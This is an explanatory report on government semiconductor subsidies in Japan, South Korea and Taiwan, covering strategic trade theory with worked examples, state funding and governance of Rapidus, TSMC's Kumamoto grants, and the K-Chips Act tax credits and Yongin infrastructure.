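# Chip subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: Rapidus, TSMC Kumamoto and the K-Chips Act

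## Why governments subsidise chip plants, and what theory predicts when rivals do the same

Chip subsidies are grants, share purchases, tax credits and public works that governments use to help companies make semiconductors, or develop the technology to make them, within their borders. Japan gives grants to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, for its plants in Kumamoto, and both grants and share capital to a start-up called Rapidus. South Korea gives tax credits under the K-Chips Act and provides infrastructure for a cluster of plants at Yongin. Taiwan also gives tax credits.

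A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC does and Rapidus plans to do. Process nodes are generations of chipmaking technology, labelled in nanometres, such as 3nm and 2nm. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it isn't a measured size.

Fabs are expensive, and their fixed cost is the same however few chips the owner sells. The cost per chip also falls as production accumulates, which economists call learning by doing. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander 1995), a survey of the field, gives the example of the 16K RAM, an early memory chip. Its price fell from $46 in 1976 to under a dollar by 1984, as experienced plants turned out a larger share of working chips. High fixed costs and learning keep the number of producers small, which can allow them to earn rents, meaning profits above what it takes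 to keep a firm's capital and labour in the industry.

The form of the aid matters too. A grant is cash towards a plant. Equity is cash in return for shares, so the state shares the losses and any profits. An investment tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a set percentage of what it spends on plant and equipment, which helps an established, profitable firm more than a start-up that owes no tax. Infrastructure aid covers the power, water and roads that a fab needs outside its walls.

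Governments may use subsidies to shift rents from foreign firms to domestic ones. This profit shifting only works if foreign customers end up paying the subsidy back. Governments may instead want a secure supply of chips in case a war or an export ban cuts off imports. A government with that aim can sensibly pay for a fab that never earns a rent, much as a household pays for insurance. Brander's survey excludes trade policy with military aims, and its models concern profits and consumer prices.

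### Two governments, two firms

James Brander and Barbara Spencer published the basic argument for a profit-shifting export subsidy in 1985. In their model, one firm in each of two countries sells the same product to buyers in a third country. A government first sets a subsidy per unit. The firms then simultaneously choose how much to produce, as in Cournot competition, and the price adjusts to clear the market.

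Each firm would like to make its rival produce less by announcing a very large output. The rival has no reason to believe the announcement, since the firm would earn more by producing less than it announced. A subsidy makes the threat credible because the firm now earns more by producing more. The rival then cuts its output, and the firm's profit can rise by more than the subsidy costs.

Suppose price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output. Each firm's best output is half of what remains after subtracting its rival's output from 12, so both produce 4, the margin is 4 and each country earns 16. Buyers gain 32, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. Now suppose one government pays its firm 3 per unit, the best it can do by Brander's formula for straight-line demand. Its firm expands to 6, the rival shrinks to 3 and the margin drops to 3. The subsidised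 firm takes in 36, but 18 of that came from taxpayers, so its country nets 18. The rival country earns 9.

The rival government has the same incentive. In this example, a government's best subsidy is 3 minus a quarter of the other's subsidy, so both end up paying 2.4. Each country then earns 11.52, down from 16 at the start. If one government stopped paying while the other continued, its country's income would fall further, to 10.24, so neither has reason to stop alone. Brander calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and the warning about subsidy races should rest on this result.

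| Case | Country A | Country B | Third firm | Buyers | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 16 | 16 | – | 32 | 64 |
| A pays 3 per unit | 18 | 9 | – | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both pay 2.4 per unit | 11.52 | 11.52 | – | 46.08 | 69.12 |
| No subsidy, third firm enters at a fixed cost of 12 | 9 | 9 | −3 | 40.5 | 55.5 |

*Country incomes are net of subsidies and leave out any fixed costs that the two original firms have already paid.*

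In the third row, however, the subsidisers together lose 8.96 while buyers gain 14.08, so the world is better off by 5.12. Two firms with the market to themselves hold output down to keep the price up, and the subsidies undo part of that. The highest possible world total in this example is 72, at an output of 12, where price equals unit cost. The rents that exporters lose in the subsidy race therefore reach customers as cheaper chips. If the exporting countries were also home to about 64% of the buyers, they would break even at these subsidy rates.

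Governments may avoid the bad outcome of the one-shot game if they set subsidies repeatedly. Brander cites work by David Collie in which the threat of a return to subsidies can sustain free trade between countries that are similar enough and care enough about the future.

### How fragile the gain is

Even when only one country subsidises, the rise in its national income from 16 to 18 assumes that each dollar of tax costs the country exactly a dollar. But taxes distort what people do, and Brander quotes estimates that each dollar of public money costs between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the best subsidy in the example falls from 3 per unit to just under 1, and it raises national income from 16 to only 16.3. Above $1.33, no subsidy raises national income.

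Foreign shareholders weaken the case in the same way, because profits that go abroad do not count as national income. In the example, a foreign stake of more than a quarter wipes out the gain. A Japanese grant to a Taiwanese company's fab therefore needs some other justification.

Under Brander's formula, the best subsidy rises with the home firm's cost advantage. If its unit cost were 2 higher than its rival's, the best subsidy would fall from 3 to 2. Firms that need help to compete are therefore the worst targets for profit shifting, which makes aid to a new entrant such as Rapidus hard to defend on these grounds. The formula also gives firms a reason to understate their costs to the government.

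Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman added that several high-technology industries may draw on the same limited pool of scientists and engineers, so a subsidised chipmaker expands by hiring people away from other exporters that also earn above-normal profits. Subsidising all these industries equally brings no gain if the pool is fixed and the industries are alike. Some gain remains, though a smaller one, if firms can partly substitute other workers.

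### When firms compete on price

The argument so far assumes that firms choose quantities. In *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy Under Oligopoly*, Eaton and Grossman (1983) examined what happens when they don't. People usually cite the journal article of the same title (Eaton and Grossman, 1986).

Their rule depends on whether the home firm correctly predicts how its rival's output will change when the home firm sells one more unit. If the rival cuts output by more than the firm expects, the firm is producing too little, and a subsidy helps. If the rival cuts output by less than the firm expects, the firm is producing too much, and the government should tax it. If the firm predicts correctly, the best policy is to do nothing.

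Cournot firms produce too little because each expects its rival not to react. In the quantity example, the rival cuts half a unit for every unit the home firm adds. Each extra unit lowers the price by 1, so the subsidy of 3 is that gap of one half multiplied by the subsidised firm's output of 6.

In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and each expects its rival's price to stay fixed, but a rival that is losing customers usually cuts its price too. Suppose each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, at zero unit cost. Both charge 4, sell 8 and earn 32. The home firm expects every extra unit it sells to reduce its rival's sales by half a unit, when the true figure is about 0.29. A subsidy of 0.5 per unit lowers the home price to 3.73, the rival cuts its price to 3.93, and national income drops from 32 to 31.6. A tax of 0.5 per unit raises both prices. At buyers'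 expense, it lifts national income, including the tax revenue, to 32.1 and the rival's profit even further, to 33.1.

Eaton and Grossman analyse what a single government should do, though their paper is wrongly known as a warning that subsidy races dissipate rents. They assume away other governments' policies "for simplicity", remarking that this makes no qualitative difference to their results, and they do not calculate the combined loss to two rival governments. That result comes from the prisoner's dilemma in the Brander–Spencer model, which holds when firms compete on quantity.

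They also assume that the government commits to a subsidy before firms act, and that firms believe the commitment. Brander describes a model by Carmichael that reverses this order, with firms setting their prices before the government chooses its subsidy. The home firm raises its price, and a well-meaning government offsets the increase dollar for dollar to protect sales. The subsidy programme is then worth nothing to the country.

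The case for an export tax is stronger when a country has two or more exporters. Each firm ignores the profit its expansion takes from the other home firms, so together they produce too much for the country's good, and a tax restrains them. Under price competition, this adds to the existing reason for a tax. Under quantity competition, it works against the reason for a subsidy, and Eaton and Grossman conclude that either effect could be larger. *Oligopoly in International Trade* (Head and Spencer, 2017) gives a threshold from Dixit's work. With linear demand and equal costs, an export subsidy benefits the country only if home firms number fewer than foreign firms plus one. South Korea, which has two memory exporters in Samsung and SK hynix, would need to face at least two foreign rivals with equal costs.

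These results apply to countries that export all of their output. When residents also buy the product, Eaton and Grossman find another reason to subsidise production, because a subsidy can bring the price that domestic consumers pay closer to cost.

### One fab too many

Rents attract new firms, so the last row of the table adds a third firm, with a fixed cost of 12, to the two in the quantity example. There are no output subsidies. Each firm produces 3 and earns 9 before fixed costs. The entrant loses 3, so no private investor would build its plant, but a grant of 3 would get it built. Buyers then gain 8.5 from the lower price, the two incumbents together lose 14, and the world total falls from 64 to 55.5.

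This is wasteful because the extra competition is worth 3.5 to the world and the plant costs 12. Most of the entrant's earnings come from business taken from firms that could already serve it. In the two-firm subsidy race, the exporters' losses went to buyers, but here a large part of the losses pays for duplicate equipment. The entrant's government might still think 3 a fair price for secure supply, but the policy would cost others much more than that.

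The entrant's country could do somewhat better with a subsidy per unit. At the best rate, 4 per unit, the entrant grows large enough to earn 12 net of the subsidy, which exactly covers the cost of its plant. Its country breaks even, and the incumbents earn 4 each. The world total is 58, still below 64.

Horstmann and Markusen (1985), in *Up Your Average Cost Curve*, argue against such policies mainly because they encourage inefficient entry. In their model, as Brander summarises it, all firms sell into a single world market and new ones enter until profits are zero. A subsidy draws in more home firms, so each produces less and spreads its fixed cost over fewer units. No rents are left to shift, and in most of the cases they considered the subsidising country ends up poorer.

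*Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy* (Etro, 2011) also assumes free entry and supports export subsidies, whether firms choose prices or quantities. Foreign firms enter until the last one just breaks even. If a subsidy makes the home firm expand, fewer foreign firms enter, but each one that does produces as much as before. The home firm gains sales and spreads its fixed cost over more output. A tax would fail because softer competition would attract more entrants.

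The two results differ mainly in who can claim the subsidy. In Etro's model, the government backs one home firm, and Etro concedes that if other subsidised home firms could enter, competition among them would eliminate the net gain. The argument therefore supports subsidising a national champion, but not an open-ended scheme for any firm willing to build. When many governments choose at once in the model, only a limited number gain by subsidising, and the rest choose free trade. If products are identical and unit costs are constant, the best subsidy is large enough to keep every foreign firm out, which two countries can't both achieve.

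Head and Spencer doubt that Horstmann and Markusen's mechanism is common in practice. After Canada's 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, they note, American tariff cuts raised output per Canadian plant. Such cuts affect a Canadian firm much like an export subsidy, which the model predicts would lower output per plant. They also note that where plants are large relative to the market, a small subsidy may attract no new firms. Schulman (1997), in *Free Entry, Quasi-Free Trade, and Strategic Export Policy*, goes further, arguing that both countries can gain relative to free trade if firms enter one at a time and fixed costs are large enough. These are fair objections to a model with many small entrants, but they are less reassuring about chip subsidies, which are often large and sometimes meant solely to create a new entrant.

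### Which kind of competition do chipmakers face?

Governments mostly subsidise fabs and research rather than each chip exported, and world trade rules prohibit export subsidies. The dispute over whether firms compete on price or quantity is therefore somewhat less damaging to the case for subsidies than it looks. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) models firms that build capacity first and set prices afterwards. The outcome is Bertrand's when capacity hardly constrains them, and moves towards Cournot's as the constraint tightens. A capacity subsidy can raise home income in either case. Head and Spencer count low-interest loans and tax credits for plant as capacity subsidies, and they draw a similar conclusion about research subsidies, provided there are not too many home firms.

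*Why Industrial Policies Fail*, however, studies governments that can commit to a policy only for short periods. In its model, investment subsidies may lose all their effect, while output subsidies keep working. Advice that is robust for one government is also not good for a group of them, because if subsidising capacity helps under either form of competition, rivals have a reason to match the subsidy under either.

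The form of competition still affects how much a subsidy can gain and who pays for it. Memory chips look closer to Cournot. Standard parts from different makers are near substitutes, and a maker has to commit to a fab well before it knows the price its output will fetch. The only measurement here is an old one by Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, who fitted a model to the 16K RAM market, using a scale on which 0 means Cournot and −1 means Bertrand, or price competition between identical products. Brander reports their estimates as 4.76 for American firms at home, about 2.8 for Japanese firms in Japan and 8.3 for Japanese firms in the United States. All three imply softer competition than Cournot, and much softer than Bertrand.

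Baldwin and Krugman's results deserve limited trust because the pair deduced how firms behaved from an assumed demand curve and inferred costs, rather than observing it directly. The same method gave contradictory answers for American carmakers. Dixit placed their behaviour between Cournot and Bertrand competition, but a later team using the same cost data and a different demand curve found them more competitive than Bertrand.

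Foundries are harder to classify. They make each customer's own design on processes that differ from one company to the next, and a customer can't easily move a design elsewhere. That resembles price competition between differentiated products, the case in which Eaton and Grossman usually find a tax optimal. But a fully booked foundry can't use the extra orders that a price cut would win, and in Maggi's model a binding capacity limit moves the outcome back towards Cournot. The same foundry may therefore be closer to Cournot competition at a new node, where capacity is short, and closer to price competition at an old node with idle machines.

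## Japan: building Rapidus and bringing in TSMC

Profit shifting is a weak argument for aid to either Rapidus or TSMC, so the Japanese government's case rests on security and on recovering an industry Japan once led. Japan's share of the world chip market has fallen from about half to less than a tenth, according to METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a progress paper from the economy ministry. RIETI's *Japan’s ambitious semiconductor plan* argues that a blockade, a war or a natural disaster could cut off the country's imports. In November 2024 the cabinet adopted a plan for more than ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI over seven years.

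### A 2nm foundry from scratch

Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, set up Rapidus, a 2nm foundry, in 2022. Most chip production in Japan is at 12nm to 40nm, so Rapidus is skipping several generations. It built its first fab at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

Rapidus can't match TSMC's volume. It plans to go from 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 within a year, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. TSMC was reportedly planning three more 2nm fabs in southern Taiwan, which METI thinks could add 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Rapidus wants to compete on speed instead. It processes wafers one at a time rather than in batches, so that engineers can get test chips back and correct faults sooner.

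Rapidus is due to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028 because Japan's fiscal years start in April. Under the plan, cash flow from operations turns positive around fiscal 2029. Free cash flow, which also subtracts spending on plant, turns positive around fiscal 2031, with a stock market listing planned around the same time.

Rapidus hopes to break ground on a second fab as early as fiscal 2027 and make 1.4nm chips there in 2029, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025). By November 2026 the company was planning three more plants in Hokkaido, as listed in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Rapidus* (2026).

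### Public money and private money

Published totals for state aid to Rapidus range from ¥2.4 trillion to ¥2.6 trillion, depending mainly on whether they include shares the government has bought or plans to buy.

| Public money for Rapidus | Amount (¥ billion) | Running total (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research contracts to fiscal 2026 | 2,354 | 2,354 |
| Shares bought in February 2026 | 100 | 2,454 |
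| Shares budgeted for fiscal 2026 | 150 | 2,604 |
| Research contracts planned for fiscal 2027 | about 300 | about 2,900 |

The second running total comes from Nation Thailand's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026). The ¥631.5 billion in that headline is the research money for fiscal 2026, which the first row already includes. Of this, ¥514.1 billion is for making circuits on wafers and ¥117.4 billion is for cutting up the wafers and packaging the chips.

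Rapidus expects to invest a total of ¥7 trillion, up from an earlier estimate of about ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Private investors have put in far less than the state. In February 2026, 32 of them bought shares worth ¥167.6 billion, or 2.4% of the ¥7 trillion. The total exceeded the ¥130 billion target, and METI presents it as a sign of growing private confidence.

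The funding plan calls for about ¥1 trillion of private share capital and at least ¥2 trillion of private loans. Even with that and the ¥2.9 trillion of public money, Rapidus would still need roughly ¥1.1 trillion from sales or further aid. The government intends to help secure the loans with debt guarantees. If it guaranteed ¥2 trillion of loans, taxpayers would be exposed to about ¥4.9 trillion, or 70% of the plan.

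### Votes, vetoes and reviews

The state supplied 37% of the money that Rapidus raised in February 2026 but took only 11.5% of the votes. The state's other shares normally carry no vote. An outside panel that advises METI had recommended limiting the state's votes to one percentage point more than those of the largest private shareholder. The panel wanted managers to be able to decide quickly, and it worried that a visibly state-run company might put off customers and lenders.

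The state can convert its other shares into voting ones if the company gets into serious trouble. METI's rules recognise three kinds of trouble:

- Rapidus is likely to become insolvent in the short or medium term, even after trying to improve.
- Its main executives can't do their jobs for a long period.
- Fraud, lawbreaking, a serious breach of contract or false reporting to the government comes to light.

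Talks with the company must also have produced no prospect of improvement. The panel wanted conversion to give the state two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass special resolutions alone, or as close to that as possible. If all shares cost the same, converting the February shares would give the state a little under 40% of the votes. The ¥150 billion purchase budgeted for fiscal 2026 would raise that to about 60%. Rapidus's finance chief has spoken of two-thirds or more.

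The government also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving the company or changing its articles of association. It can use the veto when a decision threatens economic security or the aims of its chip policy.

Outside experts review the research programme every year before METI releases the next instalment. A committee inspected the Hokkaido fab before the April 2026 payment, according to GMT8 Press' *Japan approved an additional subsidy of 631.5 billion yen* (2026). These reviews should let the government stop funding the project if it is failing. But the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus "a national project that must succeed for the national interest", as quoted in Adnkronos' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). His statement gives Rapidus reason to doubt that a bad review would end its funding.

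### Prototypes without firm orders

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 with about 150 engineers and more than 200 machines, as Chiang and Hsiao reported. In July it made its first 2nm prototype. President Atsuyoshi Koike would not say how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). A foundry's costs depend heavily on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. In December 2025 Rapidus released an early version of its process design kit, the rules and models that customers need to design chips for its process. By April 2026 its prototype packaging line was fully running, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026).

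Rapidus has been slower to find customers. When the pilot line opened, Koike said that Rapidus was working with 30 to 40 potential customers and would probably end up with fewer than ten long-term partners. In November 2025 the outside panel concluded that Rapidus was not yet far enough along for customers to commit, though it judged the sales strategy reasonable. By April 2026 the company was talking to more than 60 firms and had reached rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026).

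Tom's Hardware listed a chip project with the American designer Tenstorrent and a cooperation memorandum with Esperanto, another chip designer, but no committed high-volume order. Rapidus has said its chips could cost about ten times as much as Japan's current mainstream parts, and only higher volume would narrow that gap. The comparison is a little unfair, since 2nm chips also do far more, but it explains why a few small orders would not be enough.

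### Memory cells and a split schedule

On 23 October 2026 Rapidus's chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, still described the company as broadly on track, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged 2028* (2026). In November, however, unnamed people told Bloomberg that Rapidus could not yet make usable static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into processors. An advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to keep to its timetable, and missing that date put it at least several months behind, according to the Bloomberg report as relayed in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026).

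The individual transistors work. The difficulty lies in combining them into memory cells, according to *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026). These cells pack transistors very tightly and require them to match closely, so a process can produce good individual transistors and still fail to produce working memory.

The news agency Jiji also reported that yields were disappointing and that mass production would be delayed until fiscal 2028. The ministry flatly denied the reports, and Akazawa pointed to an outside review in September, according to FACTA's *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026). The business magazine accused the ministry of accepting the reviewers' verdict uncritically. Rapidus said it was still working towards starting mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes'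 *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

On 3 December Rapidus confirmed part of the delay. It will still start production in the second half of fiscal 2027, but only of standard 2nm chips for products such as cars and robots. High-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later, and some commercial production may not begin until 2029, according to El Folio's *Rapidus retrasa sus chips de IA de 2 nm a 2028* (2026). A spokesperson blamed customers' rising technical demands, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

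Rising demands are probably only part of the explanation. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that the high-performance design kit needed major changes, but also that memory cells were well behind and that good yields would take time even after production began. Two news organisations have described the memory problem, and Rapidus has published no figures that rebut them.

Rapidus's November answer was therefore true of some chips, but not of those that matter more to its business. In February 2026 Koike had said that most of the firms in talks were foreign and that many wanted chips for AI and high-performance computing. Standard chips will probably start in small quantities. If AI chips arrive during fiscal 2028 or later, Rapidus will have little time to fill its fab before its cash flow is supposed to turn positive in fiscal 2029. It will also be competing with TSMC,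 which began mass-producing 2nm chips in late 2025 and will have two or three years of production experience by then.

### TSMC's plants in Kumamoto

TSMC's project in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, was technically much less risky than Rapidus because TSMC already knew how to make the chips. TSMC owns 86.5% of the local company, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM). Sony owns 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. The first plant began mass production in late 2024. It makes 12nm to 28nm chips, suited to cars and camera sensors, and its planned capacity is about 55,000 wafers a month.

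METI agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion towards the first plant and up to ¥732 billion towards the second. The total, up to ¥1.2 trillion, is less than half of what the state has set aside for Rapidus. In return for the subsidies, JASM must keep producing for at least ten years, raise output during shortages and protect its technology from leaks. The duty to raise output is useful to Japanese buyers, but weaker than a duty to serve them first.

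Since May 2025, METI has also had to consult independent experts before approving such a grant and at each annual progress report. The experts check progress against milestones such as finishing the equipment and making the first shipment. The reports continue until the required production period ends. Companies must revise their plans if the market or the international situation changes.

TSMC soon changed its plan for the second plant, which had been approved to make 6nm to 12nm chips. In December 2025, after press reports that TSMC was reconsidering the plan, the minister said TSMC had told METI that there were no changes "as of now" to the timing, volume or process nodes. Two months later, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the plant would make 3nm chips. TSMC expects to install equipment and start mass production in 2028, according to Reuters' *TSMC plans 3-nanometre chip production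 launch in Japan in 2028* (2026).

The reported cost rose from $12.2 billion to $17 billion. At ¥150 to the dollar, the original maximum grant would cover about 40% of the old cost but only 29% of the new one, which gives TSMC a reason to ask for more. Extra aid has been under discussion. METI's list of chip budgets, which runs through the draft fiscal 2026 budget, shows ¥471.4 billion for domestic production sites in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and no new money under that heading since. The ministry could still pay for an increase from funds it already has.

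Kumamoto has had trouble keeping up with the growth. *TSMC flags delays in Japan after ‘warm’ talks with Trump* (Wu, 2025) reports that Wei blamed worsening traffic for delays to the expansion. METI now names land, power, water and transport as constraints on chip investment. Any public money spent on easing these constraints should count as part of the programme's cost, but the grant ceilings exclude it.

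### What Japan gets for its money

TSMC's shareholders receive most of any profit made in Kumamoto, so Japan's return on its subsidies has to come from wages, taxes, orders for local suppliers, training and a steadier supply of chips. The plant's minority shareholders are likely to use its chips, so they also benefit from the steadier supply, since a car factory can lose far more money from a missing part than the part costs.

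The main objection to the Kumamoto grants is that TSMC might have come anyway, since it had a large customer in Sony and its own reasons to spread production beyond Taiwan. If little of the investment depended on the subsidy (what economists call low additionality), most of the grant is a gift to TSMC's shareholders. METI replies that the plants have drawn related investment to the region, but plants built without a grant would have drawn it too. The best evidence in the government's favour is the ten-year production commitment, which TSMC would have had little reason to make without a subsidy.

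With Rapidus, more of any profits would stay in Japan, and the state would receive some of them as a shareholder, but the company has not made any yet. If Rapidus succeeds, foreign chip designers, which make up most of its prospective customers, will also benefit from lower prices and shorter queues. If it fails to fill its fab, Japan will have paid for the kind of inefficient entry described earlier.

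Jobs don't justify the expense either. By December 2025 Rapidus employed about 950 people in Hokkaido, including agency staff, so the ¥2.6 trillion of public money comes to roughly ¥2.7 billion per worker. That overstates the cost per job, since the company is still hiring, more than 2,000 construction workers are on site each day and 51 chip-related firms have decided to open offices nearby. Even so, the government could create jobs far more cheaply in other ways.

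That leaves security, where the two programmes protect against different risks. Kumamoto already makes chips that Japanese industry uses, so it could help in a shortage like the one during the pandemic. It would be less dependable in a war over Taiwan, because it relies on TSMC's engineers and research there. Rapidus would not have that weakness, but it would still need foreign machines, including lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML. It also offers no protection until it can make chips reliably.

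TSMC's move to 3nm complicates the argument for both. It addresses the complaint that Kumamoto was getting old technology, but the second plant's chips will be further from those that most cars use. A proven producer should also be making advanced chips in Japan from 2028, which is about the earliest that Rapidus now hopes to start on AI chips. Rapidus's process would be a generation newer, and a second supplier would reduce Japan's dependence on TSMC. That reduced dependence is now most of the security benefit Japan can get from the ¥2.6 trillion, and its value depends on Rapidus solving its memory and yield problems and finding customers.

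## South Korea and Taiwan: tax credits for established chipmakers

South Korea and Taiwan already have the kind of chipmakers Japan is paying to create or attract. Samsung and SK hynix dominate memory chips, and TSMC is the world's largest foundry. Both governments support these companies mainly through tax credits. The companies would build fabs anyway, so the value of the credits depends on how much more they build because of them.

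### The K-Chips Act

"K-Chips Act" is a nickname for successive amendments to the Restriction of Special Taxation Act, a South Korean law on tax breaks. Each amendment raised the investment tax credit for chip plants.

| Amendment passed | Large and medium-sized firms | Small firms | Credit on ₩1 trillion spent by a large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 8% | 16% | ₩80 billion |
| March 2023 | 15% | 25% | ₩150 billion |
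| February 2025 | 20% | 30% | ₩200 billion |

The tax credit rate for large firms was 6% until December 2022. The March 2023 amendment also gave companies a one-year bonus, worth 10% of any 2023 investment above their average for the previous three years. It covered batteries, vaccines and other "national strategic technologies" as well as chips, according to *The South Korean K-Chips Act and Its Impact on International Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The February 2025 increase was for chips alone. It passed by 239 votes to 14, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed* (2025). Large companies get a credit of only 1% for investment in ordinary plant.

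The plant credit expires at the end of 2029. It also covers research facilities, according to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*, a United Nations database. A separate credit for the running costs of chip research, such as wages and materials, lasts until the end of 2031. South Korea's research credits for strategic technologies are at least as generous as those of other major countries, The Asia Business Daily found, though only 7.6% of large companies reported credits for these or other favoured new technologies in 2024.

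### What five percentage points buy

The last increase adds ₩50 billion to the credit on a ₩1 trillion plant. If the company would have built the plant anyway, that ₩50 billion is a pure transfer from taxpayers to shareholders.

Suppose instead that the higher rate persuades the company to spend ₩1.1 trillion. Its credit is then ₩220 billion, so the government gives up ₩70 billion more than before to get ₩100 billion of extra investment. The cost is high because the new rate applies to everything the company spends, including what it had already planned. Investment has to rise by 6.25% for the extra investment to match the extra credit. The higher credit cuts the net price of equipment by 5.9%, from 85% of the list price to 80%, so the percentage rise in spending would have to be slightly larger than the percentage fall in price.

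The increase would save Samsung about ₩2 trillion a year and SK hynix about ₩500 billion, according to a rough calculation in The Asia Business Daily's *'K Chips Act' Passes National Assembly Tax Subcommittee*. Those savings imply eligible annual spending of about ₩40 trillion and ₩10 trillion.

During the AI-driven memory boom that followed, Samsung made an operating profit of ₩146.7 trillion and SK hynix ₩98.2 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째*. The estimated saving of ₩2.5 trillion a year is about 1% of their combined operating profit for those six months. The two companies paid ₩11.2 trillion in corporate tax in the same period, but mostly on the previous year's profits, so their tax rate can't be calculated from these figures.

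The cost to the state has grown quickly. For 2027 the government forecasts ₩16.6 trillion of investment credits and ₩10.5 trillion of research credits, about $18 billion in all, according to 蕃新聞's *韓國27兆半導體稅務減免 引發成果分配與社會回報質疑* (2026). The article's headline describes the whole sum as chip support, but companies in other industries can claim both credits too. Tax breaks for all companies rise from ₩12 trillion in 2025 to a forecast ₩32.8 trillion in 2027. Raising a credit from 15% to 20% increases its cost by a third if companies spend the same amount, so most of the growth must have other causes, such as higher investment and profits large enough to use up old credits.

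South Korea can afford the tax credits for now. The government expects to collect more than ₩200 trillion in corporate tax in 2027, a record due in large part to the chipmakers, according to the business daily 이데일리's *"삼전닉스發 법인세 200조, 한국 먹여살리네"…소득세 제친다* (2026).

### Who needs a credit in a boom?

People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a Korean civic group, wants to cut the credit for large firms back to 8%. It would require recipients to keep investment and jobs in the country and treat subcontracted workers better, and would take credits back from those that didn't comply. It also proposes a 27% tax rate on taxable income above ₩3 trillion, which it says would raise about ₩1.55 trillion from Samsung and SK hynix, as reported in Pressian's *반도체 역대급 영업이익에 참여연대 "법인세율 27% 구간 신설해야"* (2026).

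The industry replies that fabs need enormous spending before they earn anything, and that American and Japanese rivals get cash as well as tax breaks. That is a reasonable argument for a company short of money, but in June 2026 the rating agency S&P said that Samsung and SK hynix could both pay for faster construction at Yongin out of free cash flow (Lee, 2026, *Accelerated Yongin investment well within Samsung, SK hynix financial flexibility*).

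A company that can afford a fab without help may still build more when a tax credit makes equipment cheaper. Samsung brought the completion of its Yongin fabs forward by seven years and SK hynix by twelve, but they announced this 16 months after the last increase in the credit, when memory profits were soaring. Demand for AI chips explains the change better than five percentage points of tax relief. The credit may have done more for investment in weaker years, or helped to keep some of it in South Korea, but the acceleration at Yongin is poor evidence for either.

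Tax credits are also badly timed. A company with little tax to pay can't use them right away, though it can carry them forward for up to ten years. Most OECD countries with research credits refund unused ones in cash, but South Korea doesn't. Its chipmakers therefore have to wait for the full benefit in a slump, when cash is scarcer than in a boom.

South Korea's minimum tax on companies further limits the credits, and the civic group wants rules that stop credits from pushing the largest companies' tax rates too low. A company with ₩10 trillion of taxable income owes roughly ₩2.5 trillion at the top rate of 25%. If the minimum were 15%, it could use at most about ₩1 trillion of credits that year. A minimum tax matters less in a boom, because higher profits leave room for more credits.

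### Power, water and land at Yongin

South Korea's parliament dealt with infrastructure in the Semiconductor Special Act of 29 January 2026, a separate law that people sometimes confuse with the K-Chips Act. It lets national and local governments pay some or all of the cost of power, water, wastewater treatment and roads in designated chip clusters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026). Once the government approves a cluster's development plan, the developer automatically receives the other permits it needs.

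Yongin, south of Seoul, has two sites:

- **SK hynix's cluster.** The company is already building memory fabs there and plans to finish in 2033.
- **Samsung's national complex.** A state company, Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH), is preparing the ground for six fabs, which will make memory and foundry chips. Site work was due to start in October 2026 and the whole complex to be complete by 2040.

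Samsung hopes to open its first Yongin fab in 2029, one or two years early, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). The plant credit expires at the end of 2029, so much of the spending on the other five fabs will fall under whatever terms parliament sets next. Samsung will therefore have a strong reason to lobby for an extension.

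The two sites expect to need 15 gigawatts of electricity, 9 for Samsung and 6 for SK hynix. The national utility, KEPCO, has signed agreements to supply 12 gigawatts and aims to sign for Samsung's last 3 in 2027 (황, 2026, *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*). Even with these agreements, when the power arrives depends on permits and on building lines and substations. Yongin generates almost none of this electricity itself (James, 2026, *South Korea's $880 billion chip and AI plan*). KEPCO is also trying to secure 6 gigawatts for a planned chip cluster in Honam, in the southwest, so it may have to build for both at once.

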